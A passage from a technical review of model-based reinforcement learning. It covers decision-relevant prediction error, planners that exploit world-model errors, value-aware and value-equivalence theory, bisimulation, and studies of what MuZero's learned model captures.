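
Total error is calculated the same way, but with equal weights on all twelve numbers. Of the 55 models, 48 were copies of the true dynamics with controlled amounts of noise added to the relevant numbers, the distractions or both. The other seven were trained neural networks. The table gives the rank correlation of each measure with planning success. A correlation of −1 would mean that success always falls as error rises, and 0 would mean no such relationship.

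| Models | Number | Total error | DRPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 55 | −0.25 | −0.84 |
| Controlled noise | 48 | −0.32 | −0.98 |
| Trained networks | 7 | +0.43 | +0.43 |

Two of the controlled models had nearly the same total error, 0.151 and 0.152. The one with noise only on the distractions reached the goal in 97% of episodes, as often as a perfect model. The other, which had most of its error on the relevant numbers, reached it in 37%.

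The experiment's design guarantees part of this result. The planner scored predicted states by looking up exact optimal values in a table, using only the relevant numbers, so noise on the distractions could not affect its choices. Such noise could affect a value network that reads a latent state. The trained networks support neither measure, since those with larger errors tended to do slightly better. The strong correlation comes from the models whose errors Wang, Fan and Huang placed by hand.

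They also knew which numbers were relevant because they had built the world. When they estimated relevance from data, using a value function fitted to a learned model, 39% to 42% of the weight went to distractions. DRPE with these weights predicted success no better than total error did. A simple list of the relevant numbers worked as well as exact weights, but the list had to exclude distractions. Wrongly adding the colour marker, which stays fixed throughout an episode, weakened the correlation from −0.98 to −0.45.

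### Rare events and growing errors

A model with a low average error can also make a single mistake that keeps the agent from its goal. Wang, Fan and Huang trained another network on 12,000 random steps, which included very few key pickups. When the agent picked up the key, the network predicted a value of 0.19 for "carrying the key", below the 0.5 needed to open the door. The network therefore predicted that every plan through the door would fail, and the agent never reached the goal. Yet its average error on the "carrying the key" value was 0.070, slightly lower than the 0.080 of a network trained on more balanced data.

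Giving more weight to pickups and door openings during training produced the best of the seven networks. It succeeded in 79% of episodes, compared with 75% for ordinary training, a difference within the margin of error. The network trained only on the relevant numbers had the lowest DRPE but succeeded in just 4% of episodes, because its rollouts drifted away from anything in its training data. It still received all twelve numbers as input, including its own untrained predictions of the distractions, so details that are irrelevant to the decision can still affect the network's next output.

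Errors on relevant numbers also did more damage when the planner looked further ahead. The planner rounded positions to whole cells, which often removed a small error after one step. After four steps, the accumulated error was more likely to put the agent in a different cell.

### Planners that find the model's mistakes

A planner picks the plan with the best predicted outcome, so it is more likely to pick plans that the model overestimates. Suppose L plans are equally good and the model's estimates of them have independent random errors of typical size σ. The chosen plan's expected overestimate then grows roughly as σ√(2 ln L), so searching over more plans makes it larger. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as the optimizer's curse, a known effect in decision analysis.

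Much of the recent evidence comes from agents that plan towards a goal image. An encoder turns the current view and the goal into latent states, the model predicts where each action sequence would lead, and the planner selects the sequence that ends closest to the goal in latent space. These models learn without reward, so their training contains no information about which prediction errors will affect decisions.

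Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, studied a planner of this kind in a simulated maze. It improved each action sequence a by following the gradient of its predicted cost. If the model underestimates the true cost by ε(a), the direction of each adjustment is

−∇(predicted cost) = −∇(true cost) + ∇ε(a)

The first term improves the plan, while the second makes the model underestimate the plan's real error by more. To measure the two effects separately, Liu and colleagues carried out the plans from identical simulator states. The first 10 adjustments reduced the real error from 25.3 to 23.0, but after 90 it was 23.4. By then, the model's underestimate had nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

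The same model could still compare plans that the search had not optimised. It picked the best of eight recorded action sequences 27% of the time, against 12.5% by chance, but picked the best of eight gradient-search results only 12% of the time. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a separate network to propose plans and used the model only to choose among them. Choosing from 100 proposals reduced the real error to 20.2.

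*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) documents similar failures in seven of 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In those seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan in the same search had solved.

Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, formally define a model as exploitable if it rates policy π above policy π′ when π′ is really better. They prove that if policies may change over time, every imperfect model is exploitable unless it orders all policies correctly, or either the model or the environment gives all policies the same value. The theorem doesn't establish that a planner will find the wrongly ordered pair, or that it would lose much reward by doing so. For a weaker definition that tolerates small losses, they derive a planning horizon within which the model is safe. They also show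 that any case of model exploitation can be turned into reward hacking, where optimising a stand-in for the designer's goal leads to worse results on the goal itself.

One remedy is to train the model on the planner's mistakes. Dyna did this as a side effect when its agents tried a path that their model wrongly showed as open. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) does it deliberately, by correcting the planner's trajectories and training the model further on them. Lu and colleagues instead score each plan with three separately trained copies of the model, so that errors peculiar to one copy partly cancel out. This raised success on a block-pushing task from 89.6% to 92.0%, but the average gain across nine comparisons planned in advance was only half a percentage point.

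### Does the gridworld result hold for images?

The numbers in Wang, Fan and Huang's grid have known meanings, but those in a latent state computed from an image do not. Researchers can still ask which errors change the planner's choice. Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, ran many action sequences from the same starting state and split the prediction error in two:

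mean squared error = squared error in the average outcome + mean squared error in each outcome's difference from that average

An error in the average across plans affects all the plans together and may leave their order intact. This error made up most of the total error in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, however, correcting only the differences between plans improved their ranking more than correcting only the average, even though it left more total error. The results for the other combinations were less clear, and in a separate experiment with a different model, correcting the average helped more on two tasks.

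Lu and colleagues tested whether further training improves the planner's choices. Prediction error fell in all 18 combinations of model, task and training recipe they tried. In two, it fell by the same 23% on the development data. On separate test data, one of these closed 57% of the gap between the model's choices and choices made with the true outcomes, while the other closed 8%. Lu and colleagues then measured the cost error that remains after the best possible shift and rescaling, neither of which can change the order of plans. Choices tended to improve more when this remaining error fell more, with a rank correlation of 0.82.

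Plain prediction error still reached 0.61, much better than in the gridworld. Wang, Fan and Huang varied relevant and irrelevant errors independently, whereas ordinary training often reduces both. The image experiments therefore support distinguishing relevant from irrelevant errors, but not ignoring total error.

A model can also contain the right information in a form that the planner cannot use. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared four variants of a model on the block-pushing task. Linear readouts recovered the state and actions almost equally well from all four, but success ranged from 49.3% to 92.7%. In the weakest variant, distance in latent space was a poorer guide to real distance from the goal, with a rank correlation of 0.28 instead of about 0.41. This explains only part of the difference in success, because another variant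 had a correlation of 0.42 but succeeded 64.0% of the time.

Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, found a case where the planner's measure of distance was the main problem. In a world of two rooms joined by a door, an accurate model reached only 26% of goals that were 100 steps away, while a much less accurate one reached 80%. In the accurate model, latent distance stopped growing at about 80 units from the goal and shrank slightly beyond 120, so moving away could look like progress. When Singh kept the model unchanged but replaced latent distance with a learned estimate of the number of steps to the goal, success rose to 98%. The result comes from one simple environment with one training run per model, but it means that poor planning alone doesn't show that the model is at fault.

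### Four families of remedy

Wei and colleagues reviewed 46 papers on objective mismatch and sorted the solutions into four families. The first, distribution correction, mostly reweights the model's training data. Unlike Lambert and colleagues' original remedy, these methods don't need an expert's path. Several give more weight to steps that the current policy is likely to take, and update the weights as the policy changes. This addresses the problem of training on data from the wrong states, but it fits the model to one policy at a time.

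Control-as-inference methods train the model and policy on a single objective. They treat success as something already observed and infer which actions and events would have led to it. In one such method, the best model is deliberately inaccurate:

p̂(s′|s, a) ∝ p(s′|s, a) × exp(v(s′))

If an action is equally likely to lead to a state of value 1 or a state of value 0, this model gives the better state a probability of 73%. The policy's objective includes a correction for the difference between model and environment. A related method, Mismatched No More, also learned models that favoured high-value states, and often beat standard agents by a large margin on robot tasks with rare rewards. But anyone who took such a model as a description of the environment would overestimate how often good outcomes occur.

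Value-equivalence methods, which include most of the methods in the survey, train the model only to produce the right values. Differentiable planning makes the planner part of the network, so training can propagate errors in the final decision back through the planner to adjust the model, which MuZero does not do.

### When the task is unknown

All these remedies require some idea of what the model will be used for. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) argues for a more general model, which would let an agent plan in new situations and move between tasks without retraining. Wang, Fan and Huang's grid experiment offers some support. When they made the colour marker determine which of two goals was safe, a model with noise on that marker fell from 97% success to 82%, though the same noise had been harmless in the original task.

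Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, accept that a model accurate everywhere would be sufficient for planning, but argue that any network of limited size will make errors somewhere. If the future tasks are unknown, it makes sense to use some of the network's capacity to model things that don't affect the current reward. However, a low average error is weak evidence that a model is general. The network trained on very few key pickups had small average errors on every relevant number, yet it would fail at any task that required getting through a locked door. Yu and colleagues therefore propose testing a model on the uses its developers claim for it, including whether it correctly predicts the results of different actions from the same starting point and ranks policies in the right order.

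## What may a model leave out and still support good plans?

Suppose states A, B and C have values 0, 5 and 10. In the environment, an action leads to A or C with equal probability, but the agent's model predicts that it always leads to B. The model assigns zero probability to both actual outcomes, so its likelihood is zero. Yet the expected next value is 5 in both the environment and the model, so a planner that compares actions by expected return will make the same choice with either.

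Researchers have worked out exactly when a model's errors are harmless to planning. This depends on which policies and values the planner will use the model for.

### Value-aware model learning

Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, argued that estimating the full probabilities of the next state is more than the planner needs. Their loss measures a model's error by its effect on the expected next value. For a state s, an action a and a function v, this effect is

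error(s, a; v) = | Σₛ′ [p(s′|s, a) − p̂(s′|s, a)] v(s′) |

In the example, the error is |(0 + 10)/2 − 5| = 0.

The agent doesn't know the right value function v while it is still learning the model, so the loss uses a set F of functions that the planner might need. For each state and action, it takes the function in F that gives the largest squared error. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as penalizing the model for the worst mistake it could cause in control.

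The choice of F determines how strict the loss is. If F contains only constant functions, every model has zero loss, because probabilities always sum to one. If F contains every function that changes by at most 1 per unit of distance between states, the worst-case error equals the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If A, B and C are at positions 0, 5 and 10 on a line, the Wasserstein distance between the model's prediction and the truth is 5. The function |x − 5| produces an error of exactly that size, because its average is 5 in the environment and 0 in the model.

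A model that is nearly perfect by likelihood also has a small value-aware error, at most √(2 KL) times the largest absolute value of any function in F. The example shows that a model can have a small value-aware error and still be far from perfect by likelihood.

Searching for the worst function while also fitting the model can be difficult. *Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning* (Farahmand, 2018) replaces the worst case with the planner's current estimate vₖ. The agent fits a model that gives the right average of vₖ, then uses it for one round of Bellman updates to get vₖ₊₁. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) explains that if the loss is zero, the model can replace the environment in computing that update. But the model may give the wrong average of vₖ₊₁, so the agent has to refit it every round.

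### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, credit this earlier work with a similar premise but study a different problem. Instead of asking how to train one suitable model, they describe the set of all suitable models. Let T_π v be the Bellman update of a function v under policy π in the environment, and let T̃_π v be the same update computed with the model. The model is value equivalent to the environment for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V if

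T̃_π v = T_π v for every π in Π and every v in V

The functions in V can assign any numbers to states. They don't have to be the value functions of actual policies.

Each added policy or function is another constraint on the model, so adding one can never enlarge the set of acceptable models. The true model satisfies every constraint. In the example, the constraint from the function with values 0, 5 and 10 is met by any prediction that gives A and C the same probability q and gives B the remaining 1 − 2q. This includes both the true prediction, where q = ½, and the model that always predicts B, where q = 0.

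Suppose a new reward changes the values to 0, 1 and 10. The environment still gives an expected value of 5, but the model gives 1. If the model must match the expected value under this reward too, then (1 − 2q) + 10q = 5, so the only prediction left is the true one, q = ½.

Grimm and colleagues calculate how fast this happens in an environment with |S| states and |A| actions when the reward is known. They measure the size of the acceptable set by its dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which the transition probabilities can still vary. With m independent policies and k independent functions, the dimension is at most

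|S|(|S||A| − mk)

Functions are independent if none is a weighted sum of the others. The policies' action probabilities must be independent in this sense in every state. This condition holds if each policy always takes one action and no two policies take the same one.

With 10 states, 4 actions and 4 such policies, the bound is 10 × (40 − 20) = 200 for 5 functions and 10 × (40 − 40) = 0 for 10 functions. When the bound is zero, only the true transition probabilities remain. The bound is somewhat loose because it ignores that probabilities sum to one. With that constraint, 9 suitable functions are enough for 10 states, just as 2 were enough for the 3 states in the example.

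The formula multiplies the number of policies by the number of functions because each function provides one test of the model under each policy. With only one policy, the bound stays at 300 even with 10 functions, since a policy that always takes the same action provides no test of the model's predictions about the other three actions.

An agent doesn't have to test every policy separately. The Bellman update averages over actions, so a model that is right for each action is also right for any mixture of actions, even if the mixture differs from state to state. In an environment with four actions, four policies, one for each action, are therefore enough to cover all possible policies. A model that is right for two functions is also right for every weighted sum of them.

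### When the model is too small to be right

If the agent's network cannot represent the true model, every model it can represent will fail at least one test, so it makes sense to keep only the tests that matter for planning.

Maximum likelihood can miss a suitable model even when one exists. Suppose a simple model has one adjustable parameter, the probability that the agent stays where it is, and splits the remaining probability equally between moving left and right. In the environment, the agent stays with probability 0.6, moves left with probability 0.3 and moves right with probability 0.1. The state on the left has value 1 and the others have value 0.

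| Model | Stay | Left | Right | Expected next value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Value equivalent | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The maximum-likelihood model is right about staying, which doesn't affect the expected value, and wrong about moving left, which does. Grimm and colleagues use a model of this form to prove the general result.

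Grimm and colleagues also compared the two training methods on a grid of four rooms, a game of catching a falling object, and cartpole. Both methods used data collected by choosing actions at random, and the researchers limited how complex the transition models could be. Models trained for value equivalence led to better policies, especially when the limits were tight. These models usually could not meet the equivalence condition exactly, so the benefit did not depend on doing so.

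The method still requires us to choose functions. One option is to use the functions the agent can represent. If its value function is always a weighted sum of fixed features, a model that gives the right updates for those features is as good for that agent as the true model. In the room with the key, the door and the ball, an agent whose features describe only its own position, the key and the door would gain nothing from a model that also predicted the ball.

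### Proper value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, removed the need to choose functions. They compared the results of k Bellman updates in a row instead of just one. Since repeated updates converge to the policy's value function from any starting point, the choice of functions stops mattering as k grows without limit, and the condition becomes

ṽ_π = v_π for every π in Π

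Here ṽ_π is the policy's value function in the model and v_π is its value function in the environment. A model that meets this condition is properly value equivalent for the policies in Π.

This condition is much weaker than agreement on all functions. Many different models can satisfy it, even if Π includes every policy. Consider an environment with two states and one action. The action always moves the agent to the other state, and it pays 1 when the agent leaves the left state and 0 when it leaves the right. With a discount of 0.9, the values of the two states are 5.26 and 4.74. Now take a model in which the agent never moves, but receives 0.526 per step in the left state and 0.474 in the right:

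| | Left state: next state | Left state: reward | Left state: value | Right state: next state | Right state: reward | Right state: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Right | 1 | 5.26 | Left | 0 | 4.74 |
| Model | Left | 0.526 | 5.26 | Right | 0.474 | 4.74 |

With one action there is only one policy, so the model is properly value equivalent for all policies, even though every transition and reward in it is wrong. Under the 2020 definition, the model would not be value equivalent if V included the function that is zero everywhere. One update of that function gives the next reward, which in the left state is 1 in the environment and 0.526 in the model. Grimm and colleagues use larger versions of this example, with a ring of states, in their proofs.

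Their experiments produced similar models in a grid of four rooms with 104 squares. One properly value-equivalent model let the agent move diagonally, which the environment does not allow, but its errors cancelled out in the values. They also trained 120 randomly initialised models for each of several values of k, and the finished models differed more from each other as k increased.

Under proper value equivalence, a model can also predict anything for a part of the state that has no effect on the value of any policy in Π. For example, if every policy in Π ignores the ball, the model could keep the ball in one corner forever. But the theorem's condition fails for the ball if Π contains every policy, and the model can then no longer predict arbitrary motion for it. This is because some policies wait for the ball to reach a certain cell before picking up the key, so their value depends on how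 the ball moves.

### Why one missing policy matters

If a model is properly value equivalent for all deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state, then any optimal policy in the model is also optimal in the environment. This is because the model gives every deterministic policy its true value, so the best deterministic policy in the model is also the best one in the environment.

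A model can misjudge policies that choose actions at random without affecting the guarantee. Such policies can move back and forth between states in ways that no deterministic policy can. Allowing errors about them can help a small model. In the four-room grid, Grimm and colleagues found that models with limited capacity led to better plans when trained only on deterministic policies than when trained on random ones too.

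Leaving a single deterministic policy out of Π can break the guarantee. Suppose an agent can press a red button for a reward of 1 or a blue button for a reward of 2, and either one ends the episode. If Π contains only the policy that presses red, a model may predict a reward of 0 for blue. It still gives the right value for every policy in Π, but planning with it leads the agent to press red. Similarly, if the reward for blue were 0, the model could predict 3, and the agent would press blue.

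An agent can't safely leave out unimportant policies in advance, because it doesn't yet know which policy is best. It also can't test every policy, since even 10 states and 4 actions allow 4¹⁰ deterministic policies, more than a million.

### The link to MuZero's loss

MuZero trains its model on rewards, values and policies, so it is a natural candidate for a value-equivalent agent. Grimm and colleagues support this idea with a bound. Take the true value function v_π of the policy that MuZero follows, and apply K Bellman updates to it using the learned model. A properly value-equivalent model would return v_π unchanged. For any other model, the bound is

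average of (v_π − T̃_πᴷ v_π)² ≤ C × average MuZero loss

Both averages are over the states that the policy visits, and K is the number of steps the model is rolled forward in training (five in MuZero). Reducing the loss therefore lowers an upper bound on how far the model is from proper value equivalence for this policy.

The proof has three main steps. First, the average squared error on individual outcomes is at least as large as the squared error on the average outcome, so the loss bounds the errors in expected rewards and values. Next, the triangle inequality splits the difference between v_π and T̃_πᴷ v_π into three parts: the value network's error at the starting state, the model's value error after K steps, and its reward errors along the way. Finally, each part corresponds to a term in MuZero's loss.

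The argument relies on several simplifying assumptions:

- MuZero uses squared errors for rewards and values. In reality it predicts probabilities for a range of possible values and uses a different loss.
- The value estimate from the search equals the network's own estimate.
- A single policy collects all the data, whereas MuZero usually also learns from games played by earlier versions of itself.
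- The value network's largest error in any state is at most g times its typical error in the states the policy visits, for some fixed number g.

Grimm and colleagues call the last assumption modest, but their argument relies heavily on it. If the agent never goes to the far corner of the room, the loss contains no information about the corner's value, so only the assumption rules out a large error there.

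The constant C is also large. If the value targets combine n observed rewards with a later estimate, the proof gives

C = a(a + K + 2), where a = γᴷ(g + γⁿ)/(1 − γⁿ)

If γ = 0.997, K = 5, n = 10 and g has its lowest possible value of 1, C is about 4,800. The bound then guarantees a typical error below 0.1 only if the average loss is below about 0.000002. If outcomes are random, even a perfect model may have a higher loss than that, because individual returns vary around their average. The bound explains why MuZero's training pushes models towards value equivalence, but it gives little information about how close a trained model gets.

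Most importantly, the bound covers only the policy that collected the data, while the guarantee of optimal planning requires all deterministic policies. In their 2020 paper, Grimm and colleagues suggested that MuZero might come closer to meeting this requirement than other agents. It trains on many action sequences, and its model must support predictions of many quantities, including each action's probability and the probability of each range of values. They conjectured that together these might cover most of the policies and functions needed for planning, but the later bound does not prove this.

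To improve MuZero, Grimm and colleagues stored up to 128 earlier versions of the policy and value function and trained the model to predict their values as well. After 500 million frames on 57 Atari games, this agent had a higher median score than an otherwise identical MuZero, with a p-value of 0.044 for the comparison across games. Results varied widely by game. The score rose from about 152,000 to 572,000 in *Road Runner* but fell from about 79,000 to 54,000 in *Wizard of Wor*.

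### Approximate value equivalence

Learned models rarely satisfy any of these conditions exactly. In 2022, Grimm, Barreto and Singh, in *Approximate Value Equivalence*, allowed the result of k updates to be wrong by up to ε in any state. They also allowed the agent's estimates of the value functions to be wrong by up to δ. If the model meets this looser condition for every policy, then planning with it loses at most

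2(ε + 2γᵏδ) / (1 − γᵏ)

compared with the best policy. With one update, a discount of 0.9 and errors of 0.01 in both places, the possible loss is 0.56. In the key example, the agent's starting position has a value of only 0.387, so even these small errors are too large for the guarantee to be useful there.

A more general version of the bound applies to any set of functions V. It weakens if the functions in V approximate the true value functions poorly, which is a reason to include more of them. But a small model may then fit each function less accurately, which increases ε. Grimm and colleagues tested this trade-off in the four-room grid with up to 19 randomly generated functions. Some of the smallest models led to better plans when they had fewer functions to match.

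Arumugam and Van Roy (2022), in *Deciding What to Model*, treat the choice of what to leave out as a compression problem. The agent looks for a simplified version of the environment that keeps values approximately right. Their guarantee covers either the simplest model that reaches a chosen level of performance or the best model that fits within the agent's capacity.

### Bisimulation

Bisimulation, an older idea, gives a stricter answer to what an agent can ignore. It groups states together if, for each action, they give the same reward and have the same probability of leading to each group. For example, if a hall has two side rooms, and every action in either side room leads back to the hall and gives a reward of 1, the agent's model can treat the side rooms as one state.

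Bisimulation would rule out the error in the example with A, B and C. A state that leads to A or C at random has the same value as one that always leads to B, but only because 5 happens to be halfway between 0 and 10. Bisimulation separates these two states because they lead to different groups. The two side rooms have equal values for a structural reason, and those values will stay equal under any policy that acts the same way in both. A new reward function could still separate the rooms, for example by rewarding the agent only for leaving the left one.

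Grimm and colleagues point out that bisimulation helps to decide which states an agent should represent as the same, while proper value equivalence concerns which model to learn once the states are given. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, uses both theories to make the point that a latent state can be sufficient for predicting future observations but inadequate for control. For example, if two squares look identical and lead to identical views, but only one gives a reward, a model can predict every image correctly without distinguishing between them.

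### Correct for a reward and a set of policies

A value-equivalent model is correct only for the rewards and policies that define the relevant values. The two-state model in which the agent never moves gives the correct values for the original reward. Suppose the designer now gives a reward of 1 for each step that starts in the right state instead of the left, and puts this new reward into the old model. In the environment, the values swap, to 4.74 on the left and 5.26 on the right. But in the model, an agent on the left stays there and receives nothing, while an agent on the right receives 1 at every step, so the model's values are 0 and 10.

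A change of policy can cause the same problem without any change in reward. Suppose the agent discovers a better way to continue from A, which raises A's value from 0 to 6. The original action's expected value in the environment rises from 5 to 8, but the model still predicts B and gives a value of 5. An agent that learns its model from the values of its current policy therefore has to keep correcting the model as the policy improves.

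Even with the same reward and policy, a model may be unsuitable for a planner that uses more than the average. A planner that has to avoid very bad outcomes needs to account for the action leading to A half the time, but the model predicts 5 with certainty. *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2023) examines which models are adequate for planners that take risk into account.

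This limits what an overseer could learn by reading such a model. If the model's only known property is that it gives the right values, its predictions about where the agent will go and what rewards it will receive could all be wrong, as they are in the two-state example. The theory allows such models but doesn't show that training produces them, and a real network may learn much more about its environment than the condition requires.

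A designer who knows the possible future rewards can require the model to give the right values for all of them. Each new reward may add new value functions and so rule out more models. But if the model has to work for every possible reward and every policy, it can leave nothing out. Any function of the state is the value function of some reward, so the model has to predict the expected value of every such function at the next state, and only the true transition probabilities do that correctly.

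## Does MuZero learn the model that the theory describes?

To guarantee optimal plans, a value-equivalent model must give the right value for every deterministic policy. MuZero's loss encourages this only for the policies that collected its data. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measures how close trained agents come to meeting this requirement. It covers 30 agents trained on Cart Pole, 30 on Lunar Lander (where a spacecraft has to touch down safely) and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. All three environments were deterministic, so a perfect model could predict every reward exactly.

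### How accurate are the predicted returns?

For each test, He and colleagues encoded a real state and rolled the model forward through a sequence of h actions. They then compared the rewards r̂ that the model predicted with the rewards r that the environment pays for the same actions:

error = | Σₖ γᵏrₜ₊ₖ − Σₖ γᵏr̂ₜ₊ₖ |, for k from 0 to h − 1

This measure does not use the value network. In Cart Pole, the agent gets a reward of 1 for every step that the pole stays up, so the model mainly has to predict when the pole will fall.

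The agent's own policy should be the easiest to predict, because it generated the training data. He et al. tested the model's predictions for this policy over horizons up to the length used in training, which was 10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout. The error was close to zero over the shortest horizons but grew steadily with length. So the models were not fully value equivalent even for the policy that the theoretical bound covers.

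Next, they tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole (256 of them, since the cart can only go left or right) and of four actions in the other two environments. The model's error tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. The pattern seemed to become clearer with training, possibly because the agents' choices became less varied.

Many of those unlikely sequences are ones that no sensible agent would try, so errors about them might be harmless. He and colleagues therefore saved copies of each agent during training and used the model from one copy to evaluate the policy from another. Each model was most accurate for the policy from the same point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about later policies. This resembles the example of the red and blue buttons, where the model's error about an untried policy kept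 the planner from finding it. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for different policies to earn different rewards. It grew stronger when He and colleagues extended the horizon to 50 steps.

### Searching with the model alone

MuZero's search normally relies on a value network and a policy prior as well as the model. To isolate the model, He and colleagues removed the value network and scored each new state in the tree with a random rollout, as older forms of tree search do. They also ran the search with a uniform prior, which gives every action the same probability.

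| Environment | Learned model, uniform prior | Learned model, MuZero's prior |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Partly successful | Better than the prior alone, with enough simulations |
| Lunar Lander | Failed | Better than the prior alone, with enough simulations |
| Breakout | Failed | No better than the prior alone |

The same search did much better with the environment's true rules, so the failures come from the learned model, not the search method.

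This test is harsh, though, because it uses the model in a way that MuZero never does. In Lunar Lander the search could extend up to 128 steps ahead, while the model was unrolled for only 10 steps in training, and random rollouts include many actions that the agent rarely takes. When the same agents used their value networks, they played substantially better with search than without it throughout training, although that gain may come partly from the value network.

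Besides saving time, the policy prior makes MuZero's search more conservative, even though MuZero doesn't measure how uncertain its model is. When the search used the true model, extra simulations soon made up for the lack of a prior. With the learned model, the gap between searching with and without the prior was larger and closed more slowly, except in Breakout. He et al. suspected that the prior was keeping the search where the model is accurate, and they checked this in Cart Pole after 2,000 training steps. With the prior, the search stayed closer to the agent's usual actions, and the model made smaller errors on the paths it explored.

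If the model can't improve the policy much by itself, it must help MuZero in some other way, and He and colleagues speculate that it mostly gives the network a richer way to represent values and policies. Applying the dynamics function several times adds computation between the observation and the output, which may help even if the intermediate states are poor forecasts. This would fit the finding by Hamrick and colleagues that trained agents often play about as well without search, but He and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly. Their results cover only three deterministic environments and the original MuZero loss. Many later agents add losses for self-prediction or reconstruction, and He and colleagues think models trained with these losses might generalise better when data are scarce.

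### Latent states that drift

Earlier visual studies found something odd in MuZero's predictions. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues, 2021) trained small agents on MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. Each latent state had only four numbers, which the paper projected into three dimensions.

The encoder recovered much of the car's real state (its position and velocity), although no loss required this, but it also distorted that state. Two situations with nearly the same position and velocity can be many moves apart if one is on course for the top and the other is not, and the encoder placed such pairs far from each other.

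De Vries and colleagues then traced one successful drive in two ways. They first encoded every real observation along the route, then encoded only the first observation and used the dynamics function to predict the later latent states from the recorded actions. The two paths should coincide, but the predicted one ran through a completely different region of the latent space. They saw this mismatch repeatedly across experiments. MuZero's loss has no term that penalizes differences between the two paths.

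This kind of drift is not necessarily an error, because the model can still be value equivalent if the prediction function gives the same value for both regions. To test how much the drift mattered, de Vries and colleagues "blindfolded" their agents, showing them a real observation only once every few steps. All the agents still solved MountainCar with one observation every ten steps, although they had trained on three-step rollouts. With longer gaps, most got worse. In a single run, one variant with an extra loss that pulled predicted states towards encoded ones kept solving the task with up to 200 steps between observations. The extra loss also sped up learning on MountainCar, but it brought no clear benefit on Cart Pole, where rewards are frequent and may already shape the latent space well enough.

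In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) studied larger games by training a decoder to turn latent states back into pictures. In Go and Gomoku (five-in-a-row), the pictures stayed accurate for several predicted steps but were blurry after 20. In Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man and Pong, they deteriorated faster, especially beyond the five steps used in training.

An object missing from a decoded picture is weak evidence that the latent state lacks it. The Breakout decoder left out the ball even when it worked from the current screen, yet the agent scored about 359 points, which would be hard without tracking the ball. Because the ball covers very few pixels, a decoder loses little by omitting it.

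Guei and colleagues also suggest that MuZero plays well despite these errors because its search averages many predicted values. In recorded games of Go, values computed from predicted states were sometimes higher and sometimes lower than values computed from the real positions, and averaging over 15 or 30 steps cancelled much of the difference. Averaging made no difference in Pong, but the errors stayed within a limited range.

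This explanation is incomplete because Guei and colleagues measured errors only along moves the agent had played, but a search explores moves the agent rarely plays, where He and colleagues found the model least accurate. Errors in the same direction also don't cancel out. Larger searches improved play in Go and Gomoku, but scores in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man fell once the search reached thousands of simulations.

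### When outcomes are random

The model's errors in the studies so far could in principle come from too little data or training. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* identifies a fault in the loss itself, which no amount of data would remove. The fault appears when the model is stochastic, meaning it samples its predictions from a distribution.

Suppose an action leads to state C, worth 10, with probability 0.7, and otherwise to state A, worth 0. The expected next value is 7. The agent never observes this average. It sees one real next state s′, draws one next state ŝ from its model, and computes the squared difference between their values. On average, this loss is

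E[(v(ŝ) − v(s′))²] = (E[v(ŝ)] − E[v(s′)])² + Var[v(ŝ)] + Var[v(s′)]

The first term is what value-aware learning is supposed to minimise. The last term depends only on the environment. The middle term is the variance of the model's own predictions, so training favours models that vary less, even if they are wrong:

| Model's probability of C | Squared error of the average | Variance in the model | Variance in the environment | Average loss |
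|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (correct) | 0 | 21 | 21 | 42 |
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 21 | 30 |

The loss is lowest for the model that always predicts C, although this model gives an expected value of 10 instead of 7. A loss is uncalibrated if minimising it can select a wrong model when a correct one is available. Drawing more samples from the model and averaging their values reduces the problem, because averaging k samples divides the middle term by k. The probability of C that minimises the loss drops to 0.9 with two samples and to about 0.72 with ten.

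The proposed correction estimates the middle term using at least two samples from the model for each real step, then subtracts it. An agent usually can't rerun the environment from the same state to get a second real outcome, but it can sample its own model repeatedly.

MuZero also trains its value function with this kind of loss, and the correction isn't enough there. Even if the model is perfect, ŝ and s′ are drawn separately, so the model may produce A when the environment produced C. The loss then pushes the value of A towards the return that followed C. By itself, it would pull the values of both states towards 7. Subtracting the variance can make the average right, but it doesn't guarantee the right value for each state, which the planner needs. The paper therefore recommends the corrected loss for the model and, for the value function, an ordinary value loss computed from each state's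 own outcome.

### Can a deterministic model be enough?

The original MuZero avoids the variance problem because its model is deterministic, so the middle term is zero. Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues (2023) proved in *λ-models* that a deterministic model can give the right expected value one step ahead even when outcomes are random.

The proof depends on the latent space being continuous. A value function that changes smoothly across a connected space takes every value between its lowest and highest. So in the example, some latent state between A and C must be worth exactly 7, and the model can predict that state every time. The proof also assumes that the encoder gives each real state its own latent state.

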